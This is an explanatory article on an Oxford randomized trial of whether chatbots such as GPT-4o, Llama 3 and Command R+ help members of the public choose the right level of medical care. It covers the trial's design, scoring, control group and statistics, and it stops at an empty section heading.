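# The Oxford trial of chatbots as medical advisers for the public

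## The question the trial asked

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a randomized trial of whether AI chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about medical symptoms. Researchers led from the University of Oxford gave 1,298 UK adults short written cases and asked them to imagine being the patient and decide which health service they needed and what might be wrong with them. Some participants discussed the case with a chatbot. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website they already trusted.

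In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots given the cases directly named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users and named relevant conditions more often.

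### The decision a patient makes first

Someone who notices a symptom has to decide whether it needs care, how soon, and from whom. Kopka, Feufel and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Triage Capability of Laypersons* that the patient takes this first step in most episodes of care. Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and from which service. Nurses do this for patients arriving at an emergency department, and it is called self-triage when people do it for themselves at home. Urgency is called acuity, so a heart attack has high acuity and a cold has low acuity.

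Over-triage means choosing more care than the case needs, such as going to hospital with a cold. When many people do this, emergency departments fill up. Under-triage means choosing too little care, which puts the patient at risk.

In one of the trial's cases, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a very severe headache while at the cinema with friends. A doctor would start a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. The trial's doctors included subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), meningitis and cluster headache in theirs. The first two can kill, while a cluster headache is agonising but not fatal. The student can therefore make the right decision without knowing the diagnosis, by realising that the cause could be dangerous and seeking emergency care.

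How much a layperson gains from knowing the possible diagnoses is disputed. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, left diagnosis out of their review because they think it of little or no use to people without medical training. For example, someone with severe chest pain and breathlessness should seek emergency care whatever the cause. Bean and colleagues first asked participants "What healthcare service do you need?", with five options ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and then asked them to name the conditions they had in mind. The choice of service is the answer with practical consequences, while the named conditions give some idea of what the person understood when choosing.

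### Exam scores and the "front door"

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that generates answers to written prompts. A chatbot here means an LLM that a person uses through a conversation window, and the best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Online help with symptoms predates both. The National Health Service (NHS) launched its online symptom checker, NHS 111 online, in 2017. Many symptom checkers use set questions and apply fixed rules to the answers. Chatbot users can describe the problem in their own words, in any order, and leave out whatever they like.

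Interest in chatbots as medical advisers grew largely out of exam results. Researchers commonly score LLMs on MedQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, where humans need roughly 60% to pass. Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google, scored 86.5%, which *Promises and challenges of applying large language models in the healthcare domain* lists among the field's main results. *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* gathers 41 studies on exams from countries including Chile, China and Saudi Arabia.

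Bean and colleagues describe a proposal to make chatbots a "new front door" to healthcare. People would consult a chatbot first, which might widen access to medical knowledge and relieve some of the pressure on overstretched services. The idea is appealing if a chatbot can pass the exam that doctors sit. Some medical experts saw value in support outside the clinic, while others asked who would oversee the advice and who would be liable when it was wrong.

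The phrase "front door" covers more than chatbots. In NHS England's *Digital Access*, a guidance page that Bean and colleagues cite for the phrase, the front door of a general practice consists of its telephone system, website, online forms, video consultations, text messages and the NHS App. None of these has to give medical advice, but the idea has since moved towards it. The UK government's 10 Year Health Plan for England, published in July 2025 while the Oxford paper was under review, promised to make the NHS App "a full front door to the entire NHS" by 2028. Within the app, a tool named My NHS GP would take a patient's description of their symptoms, ask follow-up questions, and send the patient to self-care, a pharmacy, a general practitioner (GP) or emergency care, which is nearly the same decision the trial's participants had to make.

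A year later, in July 2026, NHS England set a timetable for the plan in *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*. An AI triage tool in the app would reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and every user of the app by April 2028. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* identifies the tool as My NHS GP. NHS England cited a pilot at a GP practice in Sussex, where 29% fewer people queued on the phone and patient satisfaction held steady. The Next Web noted in *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* that nobody had independently published the figure. Even if accurate, it measures phone queues, which could shorten even if the tool sent patients to the wrong place. NHS England gave no figure for how often the tool picked the right service.

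The Oxford results do not apply directly to this tool. NHS England says the software adapts its questions to each reply and can pass what it collects to clinicians, who then prioritise care. In the trial, participants used general-purpose chatbots and chose what to type, and no clinician received their conversations. Both still depend on a worried person and a program exchanging the right information.

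### What earlier studies had left out

By the time of the trial, there was a lot of research on LLMs in medicine, but very little of it involved patients. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, a 2024 review, sorts 142 studies by how they judged the models. Of these, 53 used test questions, 80 used ratings by medical professionals, and nine used a mixture of the two. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* reports that Bedi and colleagues looked at 519 evaluations of LLMs on healthcare tasks and found that only 5% used data from real patient care. Even evaluations that use such data may not involve patients using the model themselves.

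The closest thing to an answer on self-triage came from comparing separate sets of results for LLMs and laypeople. In the studies that Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel reviewed, LLMs chose the right level of care in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases, and laypeople in 47.3% to 62.4%. This suggests that a chatbot could help, but the advantage varied with the type of case. On emergencies the two were about level, at 66.7% for LLMs and 67.9% for laypeople. On cases that needed only self-care, LLMs were right 10.8% of the time, against 35.6% for laypeople. Most of the LLM studies also used invented, clear-cut cases, which are easier than the ones people bring to such tools. None of those studies had patients enter their own symptoms.

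When a researcher pastes a complete case into a chatbot, every relevant detail is already there. A person at home has to guess which details matter, put them into words, make sense of the reply and decide whether to believe it. Any of these steps can fail, however good the chatbot's medical knowledge is. Testing the person and the chatbot separately therefore can't establish how accurate they are together.

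Earlier studies of doctors gave some reason for pessimism. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and another in which an LLM barely improved physicians' diagnoses. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors who had its help. It was unclear what this implied for the public, which was a fair reason to run the trial. Laypeople have less expertise, so they might follow good advice more readily and gain more from it, but it is also harder for them to notice bad advice or to know that a stiff neck is worth mentioning alongside a headache.

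A German group had already tested part of this question. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) recruited 600 people in March 2024 for *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* and gave each a description of symptoms that a real patient had written while wondering whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then saw advice from ChatGPT or from a symptom checker called Ada Health, and chose again. With Ada, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT, it barely changed, going from 54.8% to 54.2%.

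This was a randomized test with laypeople, and its result for ChatGPT anticipated the Oxford one. But the participants never talked to ChatGPT. The researchers entered each full case description with a standard question and showed participants the reply, so that everyone with the same case would see the same advice. Another 24 people did use one of the two tools directly, in interviews about how they reached a decision. The randomized test therefore examined what people do with advice once they have it, but not how well they can obtain it by describing symptoms and answering or asking questions. In the Oxford trial, participants talked to the chatbots themselves. Its data collection had ended before the German results appeared in January 2025.

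### Who ran the trial, and when

Eleven people wrote the paper. Andrew Bean led the work and did the main analysis. He is a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, which studies the social effects of digital technology. Luc Rocher and Adam Mahdi, of the same institute, jointly supervised the work. Rebecca Payne, a GP at Oxford's Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences and at Bangor University, was the lead medical practitioner. She wrote the cases with two co-authors who are also doctors, Guy Parsons and Aruna Ekanayaka. The remaining authors include engineers from MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for AI benchmarks, and from the companies Contextual AI and Factored AI.

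Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) list the trial's funders in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, the Oxford Internet Institute's press release. They name Prolific, through which the researchers also recruited participants, and a research programme at the institute funded by the Dieter Schwarz Stiftung, a German foundation. They also list grants from the Royal Society and UK Research and Innovation, and support from the National Institute for Health Research's biomedical research centre in Oxford. MLCommons helped with Dynabench, the online platform that ran the conversations. Bean and colleagues say the funders had no part in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish, and they declare no competing interests. No company whose model the trial tested is listed as a funder.

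Data collection ran from 21 August to 14 October 2024. The journal received the paper on 4 May 2025, accepted it on 22 October and published it on 9 February 2026, almost sixteen months after the last participant had finished. That pace is ordinary for medicine but very slow for AI. The three models in the trial, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, were recent when participants used them but had successors by the time the paper was published. Bean and colleagues expect later models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but leave open whether people using them would do any better.

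Each participant completed at most two of the trial's ten medical scenarios, assigned at random. Retellings often get this wrong, as the abstract's mention of "ten medical scenarios" and 1,298 participants is easy to misread as meaning that everyone completed all ten. The researchers collected 600 responses in each of four groups, or 2,400 in total, which is slightly fewer than two per person. With so few answers from each person, the trial can compare groups of people with and without a chatbot, but it provides little evidence about how good any individual is at self-triage or whether people get better at using a chatbot with practice.

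## How the trial defined a correct medical decision

Participants gave two answers about each case, and the researchers scored them separately. The first was the disposition, meaning the level of care, which participants picked from five options. The second was a free-text answer to the question "Why did you make the choice you did?" Bean and colleagues told participants to name every specific medical condition they thought relevant, and gave "suspected broken bone" as an example of how specific to be. Participants could see both questions the whole time, so they knew what they had to find out before they used a chatbot or a search engine. They also marked their confidence on a sliding scale.

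### Five levels of care

The options follow the ways into the NHS, and each came with a short description.

| Level | When it is the right choice |
| --- | --- |
| Self-care | The patient can manage the condition without expert medical help |
| Routine GP | The patient needs expert medical advice, but not urgently |
| Urgent primary care | The patient needs to see a professional urgently, but does not need specialised hospital treatment |
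| Accident and emergency (A&E) | The patient needs hospital treatment |
| Ambulance | The patient needs treatment on the way to hospital |

The descriptions were partly meant to keep local practicalities out of the answers. Someone whose GP has no appointments for three weeks might reasonably take a minor problem to A&E, but in the trial that would be a wrong answer. There was also no pharmacist option, so a participant who would ask a pharmacist for hay fever tablets had to work out that this probably counts as self-care.

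A harder problem is that the definitions depend on what the condition needs, and the patient doesn't know which condition they have. The student with the sudden headache cannot tell whether its cause is deadly. The right choice depends on how likely the dangerous cause is and how much harm a delay would do. The definitions set no threshold for either, so the doctors who wrote the answers had to judge both.

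### The ten scenarios

The researchers built each scenario around one condition. They started from guidance for clinicians published by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), and chose common conditions whose symptoms people can describe without medical vocabulary. The ten were:

- subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain)
- pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs)
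- pneumonia
- renal colic (pain from a kidney stone)
- gallstones
- ulcerative colitis (a long-term inflammation of the bowel)
- anaemia
- tinnitus (ringing in the ears)
- allergic rhinitis (hay fever is the best-known kind)
- the common cold

Participants saw only the symptoms. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* mentions chest pain during pregnancy, which fits pulmonary embolism, and bloody diarrhoea, which fits ulcerative colitis. The conditions range widely in urgency but include no mental illness, injury or skin complaint. Bean and colleagues caution that results might differ for rare conditions, or for common ones with unusual symptoms.

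Every scenario has three parts. "Specific Case Details" gives the symptoms and a short history, "General Life Details" describes the patient's way of life, and "Additional Medical History" covers long-term conditions, smoking, drinking and diet. The researchers included more information than is needed to reach the answer, because a real patient also has to work out which facts matter.

Some of the same researchers later reanalysed twelve of the trial's conversations. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one in which the participant plays a 26-year-old new mother. She is exhausted, gets out of breath after slight effort and has nearly fainted. A friend has told her that she looks pale and irritable and may have postnatal depression. Pallor, breathlessness and faintness all fit anaemia, so a participant who tells the chatbot only about the tiredness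 and the friend's theory has left out most of what would identify the condition.

All ten scenarios were new, so the chatbots could not have been trained on these exact texts. After three small pilot studies, the researchers changed the scenarios from the third person to the second, so that participants read "you have a headache" rather than a story about someone else. A written case is still easier than real illness in one respect, because it lists symptoms, such as a stiff neck, that a person at home may not notice or think important.

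### How the doctors set the answers

Seven doctors took part, five GPs and two intensive care specialists, with an average of 24 years in practice. Three of them, the co-authors Payne, Parsons and Ekanayaka, set the levels of care. They revised each scenario until they all agreed that the best level would be unambiguous to a trained professional. The level they agreed on became the gold standard against which the researchers scored everyone else.

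The other four doctors, all with expertise in general practice, then read the finished scenarios without knowing the intended answers. For each scenario, they wrote a differential diagnosis and a list of "red flag" conditions, the serious diagnoses that a doctor must consider. The researchers combined the four doctors' lists, so a condition counted as relevant if any of them had named it.

The drafting doctors kept rewriting the texts until they agreed, so the procedure could only end in unanimity. Their agreement shows that the final texts satisfied them, but it isn't strong evidence that the levels were right. It doesn't show how often three other doctors, seeing the cases for the first time, would have picked the same level.

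The second panel could have provided that check, but its doctors listed diagnoses and did not set levels of care. Their lists included the condition the scenario was built around in all ten cases, so the scenarios evidently describe those conditions well enough for doctors to recognise them. But doctors who agree that a patient probably has gallstones can still disagree about whether she should see someone today or next week.

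Clinicians do hesitate over such cases. For *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), Jialei Sheng, a clinician in the public health service of New South Wales, reviewed a chatbot's advice on 16 triage cases without seeing the official answers. Sheng recorded no single firm level for six of them. In one of the six, the chatbot had given the official answer, but Sheng thought it had committed too early because the diagnosis needed time to become clear. The researchers had picked most of the cases because the chatbot's answers were evasive, wrong or inconsistent, so six out of 16 is not an estimate of how often clinicians hesitate. But the review does show that a case can have an official answer that a competent clinician wouldn't give.

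The Oxford trial gives no figure for how far doctors agreed on the level of care before discussion. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) has a similar gap. Two reviewers checked 300 patient messages and settled their disagreements by discussion, but the study lists as a limitation that it did not keep their separate labels in a form that could be used to measure how often they had agreed.

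Debatable answers affect the trial's absolute scores more than its comparison of chatbot users with the control group. A debatable answer counts against both groups alike, so it could blur a difference between them but would be unlikely to create one unless chatbots consistently pushed people towards the level that the doctors had rejected. Chatbots working alone chose the doctors' level 56.3% of the time. That is a poor score if a new group of doctors would have chosen the same level 95% of the time, but if they would have done so only 70% of the time, a good part of the shortfall could be reasonable disagreement.

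It would be unfair to mark laypeople wrong on cases that divide doctors, so rewriting the cases until they are clear is sensible. But this probably makes the scenarios clearer than much of what people worry about at home.

### The headache case, from text to score

For example, the researchers built the case of the student at the cinema around subarachnoid haemorrhage. Besides the sudden headache, participants who discussed the case with a chatbot mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The life details include the student's subject, electrical engineering, which has no bearing on the headache. The medical history lists no long-term conditions or family history of illness.

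The most important word in the story is "suddenly", because a headache that reaches full force within moments is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. People can easily leave this detail out when summarising the story. Two participants gave GPT-4o similar accounts of this case and received opposite advice. The model told only the one who mentioned the sudden onset to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a sample exchange in which a participant says their head really hurts and the chatbot suggests meningitis. The participant chooses urgent primary care and explains that the symptoms could mean meningitis.

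This answer is correct on relevant conditions because meningitis is on the second panel's list, even though the researchers had a different illness in mind when they wrote the case. It is wrong on disposition because the participant chose urgent primary care when the right advice was to seek emergency care. Urgent primary care is for people who don't need specialised hospital treatment, and it can't treat meningitis, which can kill within hours.

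A participant can also reason well and score nothing for relevant conditions. Suppose someone picks the correct emergency service and writes, "It came out of nowhere and it's the worst pain I've ever had." That is close to what a doctor would say, but it names no condition. Participants are asked why they made their choice, but this score counts only the conditions they name.

### Near misses on the level of care

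The trial's main accuracy measure counts a level of care as correct only if it matches the doctors' answer exactly. When the doctors chose an ambulance, it treats A&E and self-care as equally wrong, though self-care is far more dangerous. A student with a bleed around the brain whose friends drive him to A&E misses treatment during the journey but still reaches a hospital, whereas he may die if he goes to bed.

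Accuracy alone is a poor guide to harm, so the researchers supplemented it in two ways. They reported under-triage and over-triage separately, because too little care and too much care have different consequences. They also compared whole groups with the Mann–Whitney test, which uses the order of the five levels.

To see how the test works, take every possible pairing of one response from a chatbot group with one response from the control group. With 600 responses in each, there are 360,000 pairs. *U* is the number of pairs in which the chatbot user chose the more urgent level, with ties counting as half. Dividing by the number of pairs gives the effect size:

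*f* = *U* / (*n*₁ × *n*₂)

A value of 0.5 means that neither group tended to choose more urgent care than the other. A value of 0.6 would mean that the chatbot user chose more urgent care in 60% of pairs, counting ties as half. Unlike plain accuracy, this measure distinguishes choosing A&E from choosing self-care. But it uses only the order of the levels, so it doesn't reflect how much more dangerous one mistake is than another.

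Nobody can over-triage a case that needs an ambulance or under-triage one that needs only self-care, because those are the ends of the scale. How often people err in each direction therefore depends partly on how many urgent and minor cases the researchers included. A finding that participants chose too little care applies to these ten cases, and a set with more colds might give a different balance of errors.

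The number of levels also affects the score. Random guessing gets 20% right with five options and 33% with three. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) describes a test with only three levels: self-care, urgent primary care and A&E. The middle level covers both GPs and urgent care centres, and there is no separate option for an ambulance. The German trial of ChatGPT and Ada also used three levels. On a three-level scale, several of the near misses in the Oxford trial would count as correct. *ALLMTS* (2026) presents an automated triage system tested on 566 scenarios with 14 possible dispositions, and its developers compared results at four degrees of detail. Accuracy figures from such tests can't be compared without checking how many levels each one used.

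### Scoring the named conditions

The rule for conditions was much more lenient. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list, even if the other guesses were wrong. The researchers had asked for all relevant conditions and didn't want to penalize people for following that instruction.

Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, so most weren't trying to score well by listing everything they could think of. In practice, the test was close to asking for a single diagnosis and checking whether it was on the list of correct answers.

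The rule matters more when comparing people with chatbots, because part of any gap between them could come from the length of their answers. If each condition named had a 40% chance of being on the doctors' list, independently of the others, five guesses would include at least one match 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). Real guesses are not independent, so the gain would be smaller, but a chatbot that gives a long list still has an advantage over a person who writes down one idea.

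The rule also gives equal credit to very different answers. A participant who names only cluster headache for the student at the cinema scores the same as one who names subarachnoid haemorrhage, although only the second has recognised the danger. The separate red-flag list is useful because it shows whether people thought of the conditions that should worry them.

A computer program did the matching and allowed for misspellings. It accepted a name if no more than 20% of the characters differed from an entry on the list. "Menigitis" passes because it lacks only one of the ten letters in "meningitis". "Brain bleed" is spelled too differently from "subarachnoid haemorrhage" to match it, so it would pass only if the list contained similar everyday wording.

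To choose the 20% limit, the researchers scored 200 answers by hand and compared the results with the program's. The program wrongly accepted two answers and wrongly rejected two. Its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) and its recall (the share of correct answers that it accepted) were both 95.8%. These figures imply that 48 of the 200 answers were correct and that the program accepted 46 of them. With the two it wrongly accepted, it also accepted 48 in total, so its overall score for the sample matched the score from hand marking.

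This is good evidence that spelling and wording did not distort the results much, but the check was small. It included only 48 correct answers, so the true recall could plausibly be between about 86% and 99%. The researchers also chose the limit using the same 200 answers, which tends to make the figures slightly better than they would be on new answers.

### Whether the diagnosis matters if the level is right

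A patient's immediate safety mostly doesn't depend on identifying the condition correctly, because doctors at the hospital can make the diagnosis. Bean and colleagues call accuracy on the level of care a key metric, because later treatment depends on reaching the right provider.

The conditions that participants named are still useful because they help distinguish understanding from luck. With five levels of care to choose from, a participant guessing at random would pick the right one about one time in five. The conditions also let researchers see when a relevant idea reached the participant but not the final answer, such as when a chatbot mentions meningitis and the participant's answer doesn't. They are therefore a useful measure of how well medical knowledge passes from chatbot to user, while the level of care is the better measure of whether the user would have been safe.

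## Who took part and what the chatbot users were compared with

Bean and colleagues scored 2,400 responses. They recruited participants through Prolific, a company that connects researchers with people who take online studies for pay. Participants had to live in the UK, be over 18 and speak English. Each received £2.25, and the researchers mention no bonus for correct answers.

The researchers wanted each group to resemble the UK's adult population, so they used stratified sampling, dividing the population by traits such as age and recruiting from each part in proportion to its size. Age matters here because younger people are more likely to use chatbots for health questions. Yun and Bickmore (2025) found this in a survey of 297 Prolific workers, reported in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, though the correlation was weak (−0.16).

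Stratification balances only the traits that researchers select. CHUV's *Le diagnostic médical par IA mis à l’épreuve du grand public* (2026), a review of the trial from Lausanne's university hospital, notes that online recruitment may over-represent people who are comfortable with digital tools. A 70-year-old on Prolific counts towards the quota for that age group but is probably better with computers than most 70-year-olds. Such people should find both chatbots and search engines easier to use, so the trial may have made both look more useful than they would be to the general public.

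The trial was also open to people with medical training. In a survey beforehand, the researchers asked participants about this training, along with their education, fluency in English, internet habits and experience with LLMs. Most participants had no medical training, according to *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), The Star's reprint of a New York Times article.

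The researchers set the sample size at the minimum that would cover the UK's demographics. With 600 responses per group and accuracy a little above 40%, the trial had, by a standard calculation, about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of eight percentage points between two groups. It would probably miss a difference of three points. Its finding of no significant difference in the level of care therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

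### Three models behind one chat window

| Group | Participants | Reason for including it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 340 | It had a large user base, so the public was most likely to use it |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 343 | Anyone can download and adapt it, so developers were most likely to build specialised medical models on it |
| Command R+ (Cohere) | 314 | It searches the internet before answering, which might make it more reliable |
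| Control | 301 | Its members used their usual sources, for comparison |

The trial used Llama 3 as a general-purpose chatbot, so the Llama 3 group was not a test of specialised medical chatbots. Developers who build those usually train the model further or give it extra instructions.

The three chatbot groups each used a different model but the same plain chat window, so differences between their results can't be due to one app being better designed than another. Participants had to send at least one message per scenario and could send as many as they liked.

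Participants used GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, but not through the ChatGPT app. The Star's description of the trial as a test of ChatGPT is therefore close but not exact. OpenAI can add instructions and features to the app, so someone asking ChatGPT the same question in autumn 2024 might have received a somewhat different reply.

### What the control group used

The researchers told the control group to use any source they would typically use at home. In a survey afterwards, most said they had used a search engine or gone directly to websites they trusted, most often the NHS website. Optional comments indicated that people who started with a search engine often ended up on the NHS website too. Others relied on what they already knew.

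The trial therefore tested whether a chatbot is better than the sources people already use, not whether it is better than no help at all. The first comparison is more useful to a health service considering sending people to chatbots.

The comparison with people's usual sources is also demanding, because the NHS website is free and its symptom pages generally explain when to see a GP and when to go to A&E, which were among the options participants had to choose from. In a country without such a website, people's usual sources might be worse, and the same chatbots could look better by comparison.

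Someone who normally asks ChatGPT about symptoms could have used it and still followed the instruction. This was probably uncommon in 2024. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, 98% of respondents used search engines for health information and 21% used chatbots.

Bean and colleagues treat such use as non-compliance and describe it as limited. They asked participants how much they had relied on each source, then used the Mann–Whitney test, as they did for the level of care, to compare pairs made up of one chatbot user and one control participant. With ties again counted as half, the chatbot user relied more on an LLM in 71% to 76% of pairs, depending on the model, and the control participant relied more on search in 70% to 73%.

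These figures would be close to 100% if everyone had relied heavily on the source they were supposed to use and not at all on the other. But a chatbot user who sent one message, disliked the reply and went with their own judgement would also lower the figure, so the shortfall doesn't prove that many control participants used chatbots.

Search engines made limited use of AI summaries when the trial ran, so a control participant who searched for "sudden severe headache" would mostly have seen links to web pages. Today, a search engine may put an AI-written answer above those links. If researchers repeated the trial with the same instruction, some of the control group would read that answer first and others would open a chatbot out of habit. If the trial then found no difference between the groups, the result would be harder to interpret, because both might have got their advice from an LLM.

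Researchers could restore the original comparison by barring the control group from using AI, but then its members would no longer be doing what they normally do at home. The 2024 control group is a good guide to how people manage with the ordinary web, but less so to how they look up symptoms now.

### What random assignment secures

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a source of information. If they had instead compared people who like using chatbots with people who prefer search engines, any difference in the answers could have come from the people themselves, since one group might be younger or know more about medicine. With random assignment, medical knowledge, patience, reading ability and traits that nobody thought to measure should differ between the groups only by luck, which statistical tests take into account. This makes the comparison fair among the people who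 took part, but they may still not be typical of the public.

Participants in the chatbot groups didn't know which of the three models they had, so a model's reputation couldn't influence them. But they knew they were using a chatbot, and the control group knew it had not received one, so trust or distrust of AI could have affected the results. This would be a serious flaw in a drug trial, where researchers want to separate the drug's effect from the patient's expectations. It matters less here, because people who consult a chatbot at home also know they are using one, and their expectations affect how well it works for them.

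Bean and colleagues interpret the results by the group people were assigned to, whatever they used, which statisticians call an intention-to-treat analysis. If a participant in the GPT-4o group sends one message, finds the reply unhelpful and reads the NHS website instead, her answer still counts towards GPT-4o. Leaving her out would undo the benefit of random assignment, because people who give up on a chatbot may be more knowledgeable or more careful than those who stick with it. The analysis therefore measures the effect of telling people to use a chatbot, which can differ from the effect of relying on one.

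Non-compliance usually makes the measured difference smaller. Let *a* be the share of the chatbot group who really use ordinary sources, and *b* the share of the control group who really use a chatbot. If the true difference between the sources is *D*, and it is the same for everyone, the trial would on average measure:

*D* × (1 − *a* − *b*)

If 10% of each group didn't comply, a true difference of ten percentage points would appear as eight. Non-compliance could therefore hide a small effect on the level of care, but it can't explain why the control group named relevant conditions more often than the chatbot users, because limited non-compliance shrinks a difference without reversing it.

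### Changes to the plan

The researchers preregistered the human part of the study, which means they recorded their design, data collection and analysis plan in advance. This makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the most striking one. It also lets readers see where the researchers departed from the plan, which they did several times.

The researchers replaced 98 participants because GPT-4o and Llama 3 sometimes failed to reply before the connection timed out, and another 13 because a software error at Prolific had put them in more than one group. Strictly speaking, replacing people after assignment departs from intention to treat. But a failed connection probably has little to do with how well someone judges symptoms, so replacing those 98 people is unlikely to have biased the comparison much.

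The faults also led the researchers to change their stopping rule. They had planned to have exactly 300 people in each group, each completing two scenarios. Instead, they continued until each group had 600 responses, with at most two from any one person. Judging by the group sizes, 196 people contributed only one response: 80 in the GPT-4o group, 86 in the Llama 3 group, 28 in the Command R+ group and two in the control group.

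Changing a stopping rule is a problem when it lets researchers stop as soon as the results look good. Here the new rule kept the planned total of 600 responses per group, regardless of what the responses showed.

Both versions of the rule have a minor statistical weakness. The main tests treat all 600 responses in a group as independent, but two responses from the same person tend to be similar, because someone who judges one case well is probably better than average at the next. If the correlation between a person's two responses were 0.2, the true margins of error would be up to about 10% wider than the reported ones. That would matter for a borderline result but not for a large difference.

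After preregistration, the researchers added all the tests without human participants to help explain the human results. These include tests in which chatbots received the scenarios directly, tests with exam questions, and tests with simulated patients. The preregistered plan therefore covers the comparison between chatbot users and the control group, but not the comparison between chatbot users and chatbots working alone. The researchers had more freedom in how they set up the later tests, so small differences in their results deserve more caution.

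### People who dropped out

Another 493 people started the study but didn't finish it, and the researchers excluded their data. Of these, 392 got no further than the first survey, before using a chatbot or any other source, so they can't have left in reaction to using one. Their leaving may still have made the sample less typical, for example by removing people who dislike long questionnaires.

The other 101 dropped out later, 26 from the GPT-4o group, 30 from Llama 3, 25 from Command R+ and 20 from the control group, or roughly 6% to 8% of each. Bean and colleagues found no evidence that the dropout rate depended on the group (*P* = 0.814). A *P* value this high means chance alone would often produce differences this large, though with only 101 dropouts the test could have missed a modest effect. Uneven dropout could have biased the comparison, because if confused people had abandoned the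 chatbots in large numbers, those who remained would have made the chatbots look better than they were.

If all 26 people who dropped out of the GPT-4o group had stayed and chosen the right level of care, that group's accuracy would have been about four percentage points higher. This is an extreme case, since some of them would surely have chosen wrongly. Dropouts from the control group would also have changed that group's score.

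### The objection that nobody was ill

The participants were well enough to fill in a survey and were paid £2.25 to imagine someone else's symptoms. Ethan Goh, who leads a network for AI research and evaluation at Stanford University, said in the article that The Star reprinted that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. CHUV likewise cautions that role-playing may change behaviour. A participant loses nothing by sending one vague message and accepting the reply, whereas someone with real chest pain might keep asking until the answer made sense, or might panic and describe the pain badly.

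Researchers who use written cases elsewhere in medicine acknowledge the same problem. *The Role of Type 2 Diabetes in Patient Symptom Attribution*, an online study of how people respond to possible symptoms of bowel cancer, notes that such studies examine what people intend to do, not what they do. Participants also don't feel pain or worry as they would in real life. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* raises the possibility that fear or urgency changes how people judge advice.

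There is little evidence on how much this matters. In 2022, Kopka and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet explored whether laypeople judge written cases as they would judge real complaints. They later reviewed research on self-triage and found only four studies of laypeople's accuracy, only one of which had asked people about their own symptoms.

Bean and colleagues chose written cases mainly to protect participants. If researchers randomly assigned people with sudden, severe headaches to consult a chatbot, bad advice could delay treatment for a bleed around the brain. Written cases also mean that every group faces the same symptoms. With real patients, one group might happen to be sicker than another, and researchers would often have to wait for a diagnosis to know who had chosen correctly.

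The researchers see scenarios as an early stage of testing and recommend moving towards more realistic conditions once chatbots succeed in them. This order is reasonable, since a chatbot that gives calm people no advantage is not ready to be tested on frightened people. *Challenges in evaluating the accuracy of AI-containing digital triage systems*, a review of earlier research, suggests having laypeople enter written cases, as the Oxford participants did, to mimic real use better.

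The control group was also imagining its symptoms, so this can explain why chatbots gave no advantage only if it hindered chatbot users more than people using search engines and websites. It may have, because chatbots ask questions. A chatbot might ask whether the pain gets worse after eating. A real patient would know, but a participant can only look for the answer in the scenario and may not find it. People reading a web page don't have to answer questions, so gaps in the scenario would trouble them less.

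Doctors wrote the scenarios, and their wording probably helped the chatbots. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* reports the criticism that clinicians may describe symptoms differently from patients. A participant who borrowed the scenario's wording may have given the chatbot a clearer description than a real patient would.

The trial can't separate these effects, so its percentages are a poor guide to how often sick people choose the right care, with or without a chatbot. The comparison between groups is more trustworthy because both faced the same artificial task, but real patients might gain more from a chatbot than the participants did if worry makes them persist with it.

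## What the chatbots changed in people's decisions

Having a chatbot made no detectable difference to how often people chose the right level of care, but it made them less likely to name a relevant condition.

### The level of care

Across all four groups, 43.0% of responses matched the doctors' level, with a 95% margin of error of two percentage points. Participants did better than random guessing, which would be right 20% of the time, but most responses in every group were wrong.

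Bean and colleagues compared each chatbot group with the control group using a chi-squared test, which weighs the gap between two proportions against the gaps that chance would produce. They show each group's accuracy in a chart, and the text of the article gives the test results without the percentages. But the test statistic (χ²) depends on the gap, so a reader can work backwards. With accuracy near 43% and 600 responses in each group:

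gap ≈ √(χ² × 2 × 0.43 × 0.57 / 600)

For GPT-4o, χ² was 0.17, which gives a gap of about 1.2 percentage points.

| Chatbot | χ² | *P* | Approximate gap from the control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.683 | 1.2 points |
| Llama 3 | 0.34 | 0.560 | 1.7 points |
| Command R+ | 0.03 | 0.861 | 0.5 points |

If GPT-4o made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 68% of the time. The statistic has no plus or minus sign, so readers can't tell from it which group did better. That hardly matters for a gap this small, since even the Llama 3 gap is only about ten responses out of 600.

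### Relevant conditions

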